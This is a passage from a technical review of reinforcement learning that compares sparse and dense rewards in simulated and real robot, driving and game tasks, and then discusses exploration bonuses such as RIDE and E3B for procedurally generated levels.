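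This is good evidence that a sparse reward can lead to better behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the cause. In the minimum-time task, the episode ends only when the fingertip is almost still, so these agents had to learn to stop. The other episodes always ran for 1,000 steps. The distance reward also favours arriving early, since the arm earns +1 per step inside the target and loses points outside it. The threefold difference in speed may therefore come as much from how Soft Actor-Critic learns from each set-up as from the behaviour each reward makes optimal.

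Agents can also succeed at Reacher by chance. Queeney and colleagues found that even a random policy touches the target now and then, so the agents probably first succeeded early in training. On a task like the twenty-step chain, the agent with the sparse reward might never have learned a complete policy to compare.

### Ten hits in 20,000 steps

Vasan and colleagues then asked whether they could tell in advance if learning would succeed. For each of several time limits, they ran an untrained policy, drawing actions from a normal distribution, for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. In the minimum-time task, running out of time only moves the arm to a new starting position, so the designer can change the limit without changing the task.

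The time limit mattered a lot, because an agent may not have time to reach the goal if the limit is too short and can spend thousands of steps stuck in a useless position if it is too long. Agents were trained with several limits on both versions of Reacher and on two versions of a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, one of which uses camera images, with 30 runs per setting. The time limits that let agents reach the goal more often early on also led to better learning.

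From these results, they derived a rule of thumb that ten hits in 20,000 steps, or one in every 2,000, are enough. At this rate, about one in eight of Soft Actor-Critic's training batches of 256 stored steps contained a step that reached the goal, and a full replay buffer of 100,000 steps held about 50 such steps. The threshold would presumably be different with a much smaller buffer or batch.

They tested the rule on four physical robots that learned from camera images, with a reward of −1 per step and nothing else:

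| Robot | Task | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | move the wrist camera close to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 seconds | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 industrial arm | move the fingertip to a red blob on a screen | 6 seconds | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create, a mobile robot | drive up to a green sticky note | 15 seconds | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small mobile robot | drive up to its charger | 30 seconds | 11.0 | 160,000 |

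The agents learned all four tasks, with five training runs per task. Vasan and colleagues say learning takes two to three hours. Vector needed 4.4 hours of experience and the other robots at most 1.25, not counting resets and battery charging. Learning a camera-based policy from scratch in an afternoon with a constant reward is impressive, and contradicts the common belief that such rewards are hopeless on real robots. However, Vasan and colleagues chose the time limits so that the untrained policies would pass the threshold. The experiments therefore confirm that about ten hits can be enough, but give little evidence of how badly learning goes with three.

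The gain in final speed was also much smaller on real robots than on the simulated arm, where the advantage was threefold. On the two real arms, policies trained with the minimum-time reward were only marginally faster than those trained with a dense reward for keeping the target large and central in the camera image.

Measuring the hit rate over 20,000 steps takes about half an hour at most at typical control speeds, so the designer can do it before committing to a reward. If there are too few hits, the designer can try another time limit, or start with a generous definition of success and tighten it as the agent improves, as Vasan and colleagues did on the two arms.

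### Taking the dense reward away

Other standard algorithms can fail completely without the dense part of their reward. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same methods separately on dense and sparse versions of several tasks, with three runs for each.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a team of units fights an enemy team in a video game. The dense version rewards damage and kills as well as the outcome of the battle, and the sparse version rewards only the outcome. In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. DoorKey normally rewards only reaching the goal, so Zhang and colleagues added potential-based shaping to create a dense version. In LunarLander, a simulator from the Box2D collection, the agent has to land a spacecraft. The researchers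 used QMIX, a method for teams of agents, on SMAC, DQN on DoorKey, and PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, on LunarLander.

| Task | Method | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 8 marines against 9 | QMIX | 95% wins | 0% |
| SMAC, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | QMIX | 70% wins | 0% |
| SMAC, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | QMIX | 6% wins | 0% |
| SMAC, corridor | QMIX | 0% wins | 0% |
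| DoorKey | DQN | 12% success | 0% |
| LunarLander with wind | PPO | 148 points | −19 points |

Part of the drop in the LunarLander row comes from the missing bonus points. The dense version awards points for position, speed and orientation on the way down, and deducts some for fuel. The sparse version gives +100 for a landing, −100 for a failure such as a crash, and 0 if time runs out. A perfect agent would therefore score 100 in the sparse version, less than the 148 that PPO averaged in the dense one. The rest of the drop reflects worse performance. The sparse average of −19 is below the 0 that an agent would get by hovering until time ran out. It means that failures outnumbered landings, and that at most about 41% of the flights can have ended in a landing.

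The win and success rates don't have this problem, because they measure the same thing under both rewards. The fall from 95% to zero is the most dramatic result, but QMIX trained for only two million steps, and an untrained team presumably almost never beats the game's built-in opponent. The comparison shows that two million steps were not enough for learning to start, but not that the sparse reward makes the task unlearnable.

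Other rows show the limits of dense rewards. QMIX won no battles in the corridor even with rewards for damage and kills, and shaping raised DQN's success on DoorKey only to 12%. Whether a reward is too sparse also depends on the algorithm. With DoorKey's original sparse reward, DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model, reached 80% success in all three runs after an average of 400,000 steps. DQN did not reach 80% in ten million steps.

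Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to test an alternative to trial and error. They gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the environment's source code and asked it to write a policy as an ordinary program, using the GPT-6 Astra model. With the sparse rewards, its programs won every battle on three of the four SMAC maps and solved DoorKey every time. On the fourth map, with marines on both sides, they won 56% of battles, compared with 85% with the dense reward.

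Zhang and colleagues also ran the normal DoorKey task without showing the agent the source code, and its programs still succeeded every time. A language model has already learned in training what keys and doors are for, so the agent doesn't have to reach the goal by chance. This supports the view that a large part of the difficulty with sparse rewards is finding the first success. An agent that has to learn only from its own experience can't use this solution.

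### Learning from the goal one did reach

Hindsight relabelling gets around the wait in a different way, by turning failures into successes at something else. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as Hindsight Experience Replay. It works as follows:

1. The agent receives a goal as part of its input, for example the position to which it should push a puck.
2. It makes an attempt, and the algorithm stores every step in a replay buffer together with the goal and the reward.
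3. The algorithm picks a state that the agent actually reached, copies the steps that led there, and replaces the original goal with this state.
4. It recomputes the rewards for the new goal, adds the copies to the buffer, and trains on both versions.

Suppose a robot has to push a puck to the 50 cm mark and gets a reward of 1 only if the puck arrives there. After three pushes, the episode ends with the puck at 30 cm.

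| Push | Puck moves | Reward, goal at 50 cm | Reward, goal at 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 to 20 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 to 30 cm | 0 | 1 |

The robot learns nothing from the original attempt, but the relabelled copy counts as a success, and its reward can spread back from the third push to the first in the usual way. The algorithm can also relabel the same pushes with goals of 10 and 20 cm.

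The robot still has to learn to reach 50 cm. The method relies on a neural network that takes the goal as an input and applies what it learns about 30 cm to nearby goals. If the learner instead kept a separate table of estimates for each goal, its table for 50 cm would stay full of zeros. With the network, the robot's next attempts at 50 cm may reach 35 or 40 cm, providing new examples closer to the real goal.

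This only works if the task allows many different goals and the algorithm can check whether a given state reaches a given goal. That check is easy with coordinates but hard with camera images, because two pictures of the same puck position are never quite identical. Vasan and colleagues describe the method as limited in vision-based tasks. They add that Nair and colleagues' later extension to camera images constrains the camera set-up and applies only to movement in a flat plane.

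The learning algorithm also has to be able to learn from behaviour aimed at a different goal. Q-learning and Soft Actor-Critic can do this, but standard PPO can't, since it learns from fresh attempts by the current policy. Relabelling can also credit an action for a result it didn't cause. If someone bumps the table and the puck slides to 45 cm, relabelling counts this as a success and credits the push.

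Above all, relabelling needs failures that contain something worth learning. If a robot never touches the puck, the puck never moves, and relabelling teaches the robot only that doing nothing keeps the puck in place. In DoorKey, an agent that never unlocks the door can learn from its failures how to walk to any spot on its own side, but those failures include no example of opening the door.

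## Sparse and dense rewards compared on unseen environments

The results for Vasan and colleagues' reaching arms and for the cars trained with CaRL's reward come from the environments where they were trained. To find out whether a sparse reward helps a policy work in new environments, researchers have to change only the reward and then test the trained policies in an environment they haven't seen. Few researchers have done this, and their results disagree.

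### Five agents on new roads

The most direct comparison comes from Khanzada and Kwon, who trained agents on two tasks in the driving simulator CARLA. In lane following, the agent's car is alone on the road and must reach the end of a route without a collision. In overtaking, it starts behind another car and must pass that car and return to its lane before a finish line. The other car follows a script and swerves slightly when the agent comes within 20 metres.

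The agents receive a simplified overhead image of the road, with each kind of object in a different colour, and a signal when they hit something or cross a lane marking. They choose one of ten combinations of throttle and steering every tenth of a second, for up to 100 seconds. The test routes are new to them but lie in the same town as the training routes, so only the layout changes.

The dense reward for lane following penalises drifting from the lane's centre, pointing the wrong way, driving too slowly, crossing markings and colliding. It also gives points for progress and a bonus of 200 at the goal. For overtaking, the dense reward gives points for progress and for passing the other car, and penalises early lane changes and collisions. The sparse reward is 1 if the episode ends in success and 0 otherwise.

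All five agents use DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, known as a world model. One agent learns from the dense reward and one from the sparse reward. A third adds hindsight relabelling to the sparse reward. The fourth, which Khanzada and Kwon propose, learns from the sparse reward with help from the dense agent, as follows:

1. The dense agent finishes its training and becomes the teacher. Its world model no longer changes.
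2. A new agent, the student, starts from random weights and drives with the sparse reward only.
3. The algorithm runs the student's recorded drives through both world models. It penalises the student's model wherever its internal description of the scene, or its prediction of the next one, differs from the teacher's.
4. The student trains its policy inside its own world model. It never copies the teacher's actions or its estimates of future reward.

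This transfer from teacher to student is called distillation. The fifth agent combines distillation with relabelling. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Agent | Lane following, seen routes | Lane following, unseen routes | Overtaking, seen routes | Overtaking, unseen routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 69.51% | 40.30% | 95.29% | 0.23% |
| Sparse | 0% | 1.17% | 0% | 0% |
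| Sparse, relabelling | 66.34% | 45.52% | 1.06% | 0.34% |
| Sparse, distilled | 92.48% | 49.52% | 93.15% | 6.17% |
| Sparse, distilled, relabelling | 0% | 1.68% | 0% | 0% |

The plain sparse agent never learned to drive, so its results are not evidence about generalisation. It scored 1.17% on unseen lane-following routes, with a standard deviation of 1.65 points, which is what one run at 3.5% and two at zero would give.

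### A 27-fold gain

On unseen overtaking routes, the distilled agent succeeded 6.17% of the time and its dense teacher 0.23%. Khanzada and Kwon emphasise that this is a 27-fold difference, but both rates are low. The distilled agent's success rate was 93% lower than on familiar routes, and it collided 27 times per kilometre, about as often as its teacher.

The ratio is also unstable. The teacher's 0.23% has a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so a score one standard deviation higher would have roughly halved the ratio, and one standard deviation lower would have pushed it into the hundreds.

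Khanzada and Kwon define success in one place as reaching the goal area without a collision and in another as completing a full overtake. Only the first definition fits their results, because on the training routes the dense agent succeeded in 95% of episodes but completed the overtake in only 71%. Between the training routes and the new ones, the rate of completed overtakes fell from 71.24% to 0.68% for the dense agent, which served as the teacher, and from 93.28% to 11.03% for the distilled student. The student's rate on the new routes was about 16 times the teacher's, but it was already well ahead on the training routes.

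Lane following is more informative, because three of the agents learned it and kept a good part of their skill. The distilled agent beat its teacher by 23 points on seen routes and by 9 on unseen ones. Its success fell by 43 points from seen to unseen routes, compared with 29 for the dense agent and 21 for the relabelling agent. The distilled agent is still the best of these choices for a new road, but the simplest explanation is that it learned the task better and kept part of that lead, not that its skill transfers unusually well.

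Khanzada and Kwon explain the student's success differently. They argue that dense rewards teach a good world model but bias the policy, and that the student gets the good world model without the bias. This may be right, but the student, unlike the teacher, also had a fully trained world model to learn from, which took an earlier round of training to produce. A second student with the same help and the dense reward would have separated the two explanations, but the five agents did not include one. Khanzada and Kwon also conclude that copying the world model works better than copying actions, although none of the five agents copies actions.

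The distilled agent's advantage doesn't show that designers should do without dense rewards, because it depends on a teacher that was trained with one. An agent trained on the same sparse reward without the teacher couldn't drive.

The failure of the combined agent is a further reason for caution. Relabelling and distillation each produced a working lane follower when used alone, but combining them did not. Khanzada and Kwon suspect that the two methods interfere with each other. They may well be right, but such a strange result suggests that the other results may be sensitive to details of the training.

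The relabelling agent is better evidence for sparse rewards than the distilled one, because it never used a dense reward, directly or through a teacher. It did about as well as the dense agent on the seen lane-following routes and 5 points better on the unseen ones, with a standard deviation of about 2 points for each agent. This would be expected if dense rewards make a policy overfit to its training routes.

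The relabelling agent also drove worse, with 17 collisions per kilometre on new routes against 10 for the dense agent, and more than twice as many lane-marking violations. The comparison may also be confounded. Relabelling ordinarily requires the agent to receive its goal as an input, and Khanzada and Kwon call this agent goal-conditioned, but the observations they list, which they say all the agents share, include neither the goal nor the route. If the relabelling agent did receive this information, that alone could explain its five-point advantage on unfamiliar roads.

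### Robot arms and a moved camera

Dense rewards did better in a study of robot arms. In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The model had learned from demonstrations, and they trained it further by reinforcement learning, either with only a reward for completing the task or with a dense reward added to it.

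Their dense reward divides a task into reaching for an object, placing it and letting go. While the robot reaches, the reward at each step is

r = λ(d_before − d_after),

where d is the distance from gripper to object, divided by that distance at the start of the phase, and λ is a constant. If the gripper starts 40 cm away and moves 10 cm closer, it earns 0.25λ, and it loses the same amount if it moves back. While the robot places the object, d measures how far the object is from its destination. After the release, the robot earns reward for moving its gripper away. A program works out the current phase from the gripper and the positions of the objects.

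Pan and colleagues tested the policies on simulated tasks in which the camera had moved or the robot and objects started in different positions. Every policy in this table received extra visual features that describe the scene's spatial layout.

| Further training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 83.25% |
| Sparse reward | 77.50% |
| Dense reward | 83.00% |
| Dense reward and exploration guided by the spatial features | 83.75% |

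With the sparse reward, further training made the policy worse. The dense reward prevented this, but the policy did barely better than it had without further training. Each evaluation covered 400 episodes, so the full method's half-point advantage amounts to two episodes. The 5.5-point difference between the sparse and dense rewards is large enough to take seriously, though each setting was run with only two random seeds.

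However, Pan and colleagues trained these policies on a small sample of the altered camera positions and starting states before the test. The percentages therefore measure how well a policy adapts from a few examples, not how well it performs in conditions absent from its training. For policies without this extra training, Pan and colleagues plot success over the course of training and report that dense rewards led to faster and smoother progress, but they give no final percentages.

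The original policy already succeeded about four times in five, so the usual problem with sparse rewards, too few successes to learn from, doesn't explain the result. Pan and colleagues blame credit assignment. An episode can last 240 steps, and a single reward at the end reinforces everything the robot did on the way, including movements that happened to coincide with some irrelevant visual cue. Such coincidences would average out over many varied episodes, but with a small sample the policy may come to rely on them and then fail when the camera moves. They did not test this mechanism directly, but it fits the results. If it is correct, a sparse reward can hurt robustness even when the policy earns it often.

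### Sparse first, dense later

A designer can also use both kinds of reward, one after the other. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, took this idea from toddlers, who wander before they pursue particular goals, and from the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. Once food appeared in a maze, rats that had explored it without food did better than rats that had found food there from the start. Park and colleagues compared four schedules: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. They tried three switching times, all in the first 40% of training.

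One test changed the wall textures in a ViZDoom room where the agent had to walk to the correct one of two objects. The agent trained with three textures and was tested with three others. Park and colleagues report that the sparse-then-dense schedule generalised best, but they show this only as curves, without numerical results. Reaching the correct object earned 10 points, and the dense reward added 5 for getting within 100 units of it. In a room of 700 by 700 units, that area covers about 6% of the floor. In the rest of the room, the dense reward gave the agent no more guidance than the sparse one.

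They do give numbers for a Minecraft maze with three possible goals. The agents trained on two goals, picked at random, and were then tested on all three. For the two mixed schedules, the table shows the best of the three switching times for each goal.

| Reward during training | Goal 0 | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 64.9 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| Dense | 67.3 | 69.5 | 57.5 |
| Sparse, then dense | 81.9 | 77.2 | 63.6 |
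| Dense, then sparse | 64.0 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

The purely sparse reward didn't outperform the purely dense one on any goal. The mixed schedule that started sparse did best on all three, although using the best of its three switching times biases the comparison in its favor. On goal 2, which Park and colleagues designed to be the hardest, the schedule's worst switching time scored 57.6, no better than the dense reward alone. It isn't clear whether the score for a goal covers only agents that had never trained on it.

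The dense reward was again very small. Within five blocks of the goal, it gave the agent 0.001 for each step closer, while the reward for reaching the goal was 1. Surprisingly, this small addition raised the score from 65 to 82 when introduced late, but only to 67 when introduced early. The result deserves replication.

On a simulated six-jointed arm, with a new target in every episode, the effect was larger. Agents reached 94% success with the best sparse-then-dense schedule, 64% with the dense reward throughout, and 0% with the sparse reward throughout. The sparse phase apparently helped even though the sparse reward alone did not teach the agents to reach the target. One possible reason is that these agents learned with Soft Actor-Critic, whose replay buffer may have held more varied experience when the dense phase began. That would support a weaker form of the exploration argument, that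 a period without guidance is useful if guidance follows. But the new targets came from the same range as those in training, so the result is more about learning than about transfer.

Park and colleagues explain the benefit by the shape of the solution the network reaches. They measure sharpness, which is how much the policy's loss can rise when the network's weights change slightly. Researchers often expect low sharpness to go with good generalisation. In the LunarLander task, the best sparse-then-dense schedule had the lowest sharpness, 7.5 against 8.7 for the dense reward, but the standard deviations were 3.4 and 4.4. With the other two switching times, sharpness was 27 and 1,232. On the six-jointed arm, the purely sparse agents had the lowest sharpness but never reached the target. Park and colleagues plausibly attribute this low sharpness to the network barely changing during training,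 but the result also means that low sharpness alone is weak evidence of how well a policy will do.

### Children, apples and a blocked path

Tolman's mazes also inspired an experiment designed to test directly whether dense rewards make detours harder. Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, had children aged four to six steer through 3D mazes on a screen, using a controller with the same four actions that a learning agent would have. Each maze had three phases:

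1. In the dense condition, a trail of apples led to the goal. In the sparse condition, there were no apples, and the children explored freely.
2. The apples disappeared, and all the children had to find the goal.
3. The goal stayed where it was, but a barrier now blocked the main path to it.

Kosoy and colleagues expected the apples to help in the second phase, because the children could repeat the route they had followed, and to hurt in the third, because they would know little of the maze beyond that route. They expected the same of reinforcement learning agents, and thought some might never find the goal once the path was blocked.

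In the preliminary data, children who had followed the apples did explore less. To the researchers' surprise, this did not hurt their performance when the path was blocked. Kosoy and colleagues gave no figures for either finding and said they didn't know the reason.

In a related experiment, children first explored a maze without a goal and then looked for a sweet in it. Those who had seen about 71% of the maze needed 66 steps on average, and those who had seen about 22% needed 95. When the direct path was blocked, the amount of earlier exploration no longer predicted how many steps a child took. So exploring seems to have helped children find the goal, but not get around an obstacle. The first finding is only a correlation, though, since a child who handles the controller well will both see more of the maze and reach the sweet sooner.

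The comparison of apples and no apples seems never to have been published in full. In a conference abstract with the same title, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues report that they tested the planned 60 children but give no results by condition. *Exploring exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and Chan, 2020), a later summary for a general audience, covers only the free-exploration experiment. None of these publications reports how trained agents did in the blocked maze. The hypothesis that dense rewards make detours harder to find is therefore still open for agents, and the little evidence from children goes against it.

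### Reconciling the results

Some of the disagreement comes from comparisons in which the sparse-reward agent had not learned its task. An agent that fails everywhere will do worse than a dense-reward agent on any test, whatever effect dense rewards have on generalisation. A fair comparison needs agents that perform about equally well in training. The closest match is between the dense and relabelling agents in lane following, at 70% and 66% on the seen routes, where the sparse reward had a modest advantage on new routes. Researchers could make such comparisons by saving each agent at several points in training and comparing versions with similar success on the training routes.

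The dense rewards also differ in what they measure. A trail of apples marks one path, and it would lead a child or an agent into a barrier across that path. Pan and colleagues' reward measures the distance between the gripper and the object, which the agent should reduce wherever the camera is placed. Policies trained on the second kind of reward should carry over better, although a bad reward can harm a finished policy only through the habits the policy learned from it during training.

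The studies also differed in what they changed. Khanzada and Kwon changed the roads, Pan and colleagues changed the camera and the starting positions, and Park and colleagues changed the wall textures or the goal. Wide exploration could plausibly prepare an agent for a blocked corridor, because it may have walked the other corridors before, but not for new wall textures, which it never saw in training. If the sparse-then-dense schedule did help with new textures, it was probably just because the agents had learned the task better.

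None of these differences explains the most striking result, the drop in overtaking. The dense agent fell from 95% to almost nothing, and the distilled agent, which had a sparse reward and a better world model, fell from 93% to 6%. The reward is unlikely to be the main cause, because both agents failed despite having such different rewards. Both had trained on a fixed set of routes, and they probably learned to overtake on those routes without learning to overtake in general.

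## Training on ever-changing levels and the failure of exploration bonuses

An agent that trains on a fixed set of levels can succeed by memorising them. Procedural generation can easily supply so many levels that memorising them no longer helps. This works well if the agent reaches the goal often enough to learn. When it rarely reaches the goal, changing levels make the search harder, because the usual exploration bonuses depend on telling familiar places from new ones.

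### How many levels it takes

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents cope with new levels. The agent's character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. Later researchers moved the coin to test the effect of always placing it at the far right.

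Some agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator without further learning. The table shows the share of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small neural network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
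|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The reward was identical in every row. Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new levels, so narrow training data alone can produce a large generalisation gap. The network also matters, since the deeper one needed far fewer levels to close most of the gap.

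Other tasks need more levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents to find the exit of randomly generated mazes, again with a single reward for reaching it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 87% of new ones, and the gap between training mazes and new ones disappeared only at 128,000.

Training on more levels can also improve performance on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, in which agents learn skills that help them on other levels. Easy levels are especially important when rewards are sparse, because agents can succeed on them early in training. The original CoinRun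 has a sparse reward, but agents find it without much trouble. It mixes levels of three difficulties, and its designers made sure that existing algorithms could learn it.

One of their experiments is relevant to the argument that sparse rewards help because a wider search teaches a more general policy. They trained agents on 500 levels, kept the reward unchanged, and either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or strengthened an incentive for the policy to stay random. Both changes raised success on new levels by more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large network weights. This supports the argument, but random actions also disrupt memorised sequences of moves, which could explain the gain without any wider exploration.

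If a designer can't get more levels, an agent can train on imagined ones. In *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) trained agents on 200 Procgen levels for only a million steps, then continued training them inside a learned world model. They distorted the imagined episodes, for example by changing a scene until its predicted value shifted, which could make a goal or an obstacle appear. In games with sparse rewards, they report better generalisation than with undistorted imagined episodes. However, they also added a penalty for ending an episode without success, so the agents did not learn from the sparse reward alone.

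### Counting visits when nothing repeats

For agents that almost never reach the goal, a common remedy is an exploration bonus, a reward that the agent gives itself for visiting new or surprising situations. The simplest kind counts visits:

r = r_task + β / √N(s)

N(s) counts the agent's visits to state s over all of training, including the current one, and β sets the weight of the bonus.

Suppose an agent is exploring a fixed maze of ten rooms in a row, with the goal in the last room and β = 1. It has visited each tile in the first room 10,000 times and each tile in the second room 100 times, and has just entered the third for the first time. The bonus is 0.01 per step in the first room, 0.1 in the second and 1 in the third, so the agent learns to head for the third room. As it spends time there, the bonus fades, and the fourth room then offers the largest bonus.

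If the maze changes in every episode, a tile in the new maze is a different state from the tile in the same position in the old one, because the state includes the layout. The counts from earlier episodes therefore no longer help. Nearly every state has N = 1, and each step onto an unvisited tile earns 1, whether it leads through a door or into a corner. A second visit to a tile earns 0.71 and a third earns 0.58, which still discourages pacing back and forth. But twenty unvisited tiles in the first room earn as much as twenty on the way to the goal.

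The opposite can happen if the agent sees only the few tiles around it. An algorithm that counts these partial views will treat a grey wall in a new maze as familiar, so the bonus fades even in rooms the agent has never entered. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes both problems. In its experiments on changing 12-room mazes, the count bonus fell to very low values early in training, while the agents had not yet found the goal.

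They also measured directly how much changing the maze matters. Agents explored ten-room mazes in MiniGrid with no reward except a bonus, for 50 million steps in total and 200 steps per episode. Besides visit counts, they tried two popular forms of curiosity:

- Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network. Its error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar inputs, is the bonus.
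- The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) gives a bonus when the agent fails to predict the result of its own action.

| Bonus | Farthest room, same maze every time | Farthest room, new maze every time |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |

RIDE is Raileanu and Rocktäschel's own method. A random policy did not leave the first room even when the maze stayed the same.

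Another of their tasks shows the same effect with a task reward. The agent has to find keys hidden in boxes, move balls that block the doors, and pick up a target object. Agents with visit counts, RND, or no bonus all learned the task when the maze stayed the same, but none did when it changed in every episode. The reward was equally sparse in both versions, so the failure came from the changing layout.

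### Rewarding actions that change something

RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, gives a bonus for how much an action changes the agent's situation:

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that a neural network computes from state s. The double bars denote the distance between the features before and after the step. N_ep(s′) is the number of visits to the new state s′ within the current episode only.

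The network learns its features from two prediction tasks. The first is to predict which action the agent took, given the features before and after a step. The second is to predict the features after the step, given the earlier features and the action. Information that the agent can't influence, such as the texture of the walls, helps with neither task, so the features tend to leave it out. The policy has a separate network, because otherwise the agent could increase its bonus just by pushing the features of different states further apart.

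Opening a door changes the features a lot in any maze, so the bonus still gives direction when the layout is new. Raileanu and Rocktäschel recorded the average bonus for each type of action in seven-room mazes:

| Bonus | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

Only the ratios between bonuses for different actions matter, because the designer can rescale each method's bonus. RIDE's bonus is 2.7 times as large for opening a door as for moving forward, RND's is 1.2 times as large, and ICM's is about the same for both.

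The count in the denominator keeps the agent from opening and closing the same door forever. If each opening changes the features by 1, the first earns a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the count, agents in 12-room mazes went back and forth between two states and visited at most ten different states per episode, compared with about 100 for the full method. Agents trained with a bonus that used only the within-episode count solved none of the paper's tasks.

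With the full method, agents reached the goal of the 12-room mazes within 100 million steps. By then, agents with the ordinary count bonus had explored about half of the maze, and agents with RND or ICM were still in the first two rooms.

Unlike potential-based shaping, RIDE is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. An agent might, for instance, keep causing changes instead of completing its task. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested this in a grid with moving obstacles, where chasing the obstacles earned large bonuses but a collision subtracted a point and ended the episode. The agent still learned to avoid the obstacles, though it might not have done so with a weaker penalty.

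### When states don't repeat even within an episode

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), a team that included both of RIDE's inventors, found in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* that the within-episode count was more important than it had seemed. They removed it from three methods designed for changing levels: RIDE, NovelD and AGAC. NovelD rewards moving to a state that looks more novel than the previous one, but only on the first visit to that state in an episode. AGAC rewards the agent for behaving differently from a second network that tries to imitate it, and adds a within-episode count bonus.

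Without the count, all three methods failed to learn on a standard MiniGrid task, and on other MiniGrid tasks they failed or learned much more slowly. This is a stronger result than in the original RIDE experiments, where the version without the count could still solve the easier tasks.

A within-episode count only works if states repeat exactly, and outside a simple grid they may never do so. Henaff and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose camera view includes a clock, a television or trees moving outside the window. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, the observation contains a counter that goes up with almost every step. Nearly every state therefore appears only once per episode (N_ep = 1), and NovelD failed on 14 of 16 tasks.

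The designer can choose to count only part of the observation, but the right part depends on the task. Counting positions worked very well for navigation but failed on every task that required using objects, such as picking up a wand and zapping it. Counting the game's text messages worked on the object tasks but failed at navigation. Counting map images worked in a series of six rooms with open doors but failed when the doors started closed. Each time the agent opened a door, the image changed slightly, so every position it had already visited counted as new again.

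Henaff and colleagues' own method, E3B, replaces the count with a measure of how different the current state is from earlier ones in the same episode:

b(s_t) = φ(s_t)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s_t), where C = λI + Σ φ(s_i) φ(s_i)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, i = 1 to t − 1. The features φ come from a network trained to predict the agent's actions, as in RIDE. The matrix C records the directions of earlier features, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant, set to 0.1 in the MiniHack experiments. Inverting C makes the bonus larger in directions that have come up less often.

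This bonus generalises the count, which it reduces to when every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The diagonal of C then holds the number of earlier visits to each state plus λ. The bonus for a state the agent has visited n times before is 1/(n + λ), which is 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.48 on the third.

The advantage appears when states are similar but never identical. Suppose there are two features and the agent has so far seen ten states with features (1, 0). C has 10.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so three possible next states earn these bonuses:

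- (1, 0), the same as before: 1/10.1 = 0.10
- (0.9, 0.1), almost the same: 0.81/10.1 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.18
- (0, 1), completely different: 1/0.1 = 10

A count would treat the second and third states as equally new. E3B gives the third more than fifty times as large a bonus.

E3B clearly did better overall than RND, ICM, RIDE and every version of NovelD across the 16 MiniHack tasks, with five runs per method. When Henaff and colleagues calculated the elliptical bonus over the agent's whole training instead of within each episode, the agent did significantly worse. Novelty within an episode therefore seems to be what matters when levels change.

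These experiments did need some engineering for particular tasks, although Henaff and colleagues present E3B as needing none. The seven tasks that involve using objects normally offer 78 actions, and none of the methods could learn these tasks with the full set. Agents collected bonuses through actions that only produced new messages, such as trying to pay a shopkeeper who wasn't there. The choice of features had kept the step counter from making everything look new, but it didn't prevent this problem, so Henaff and colleagues removed the actions that the tasks didn't need.

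### What all the levels have in common

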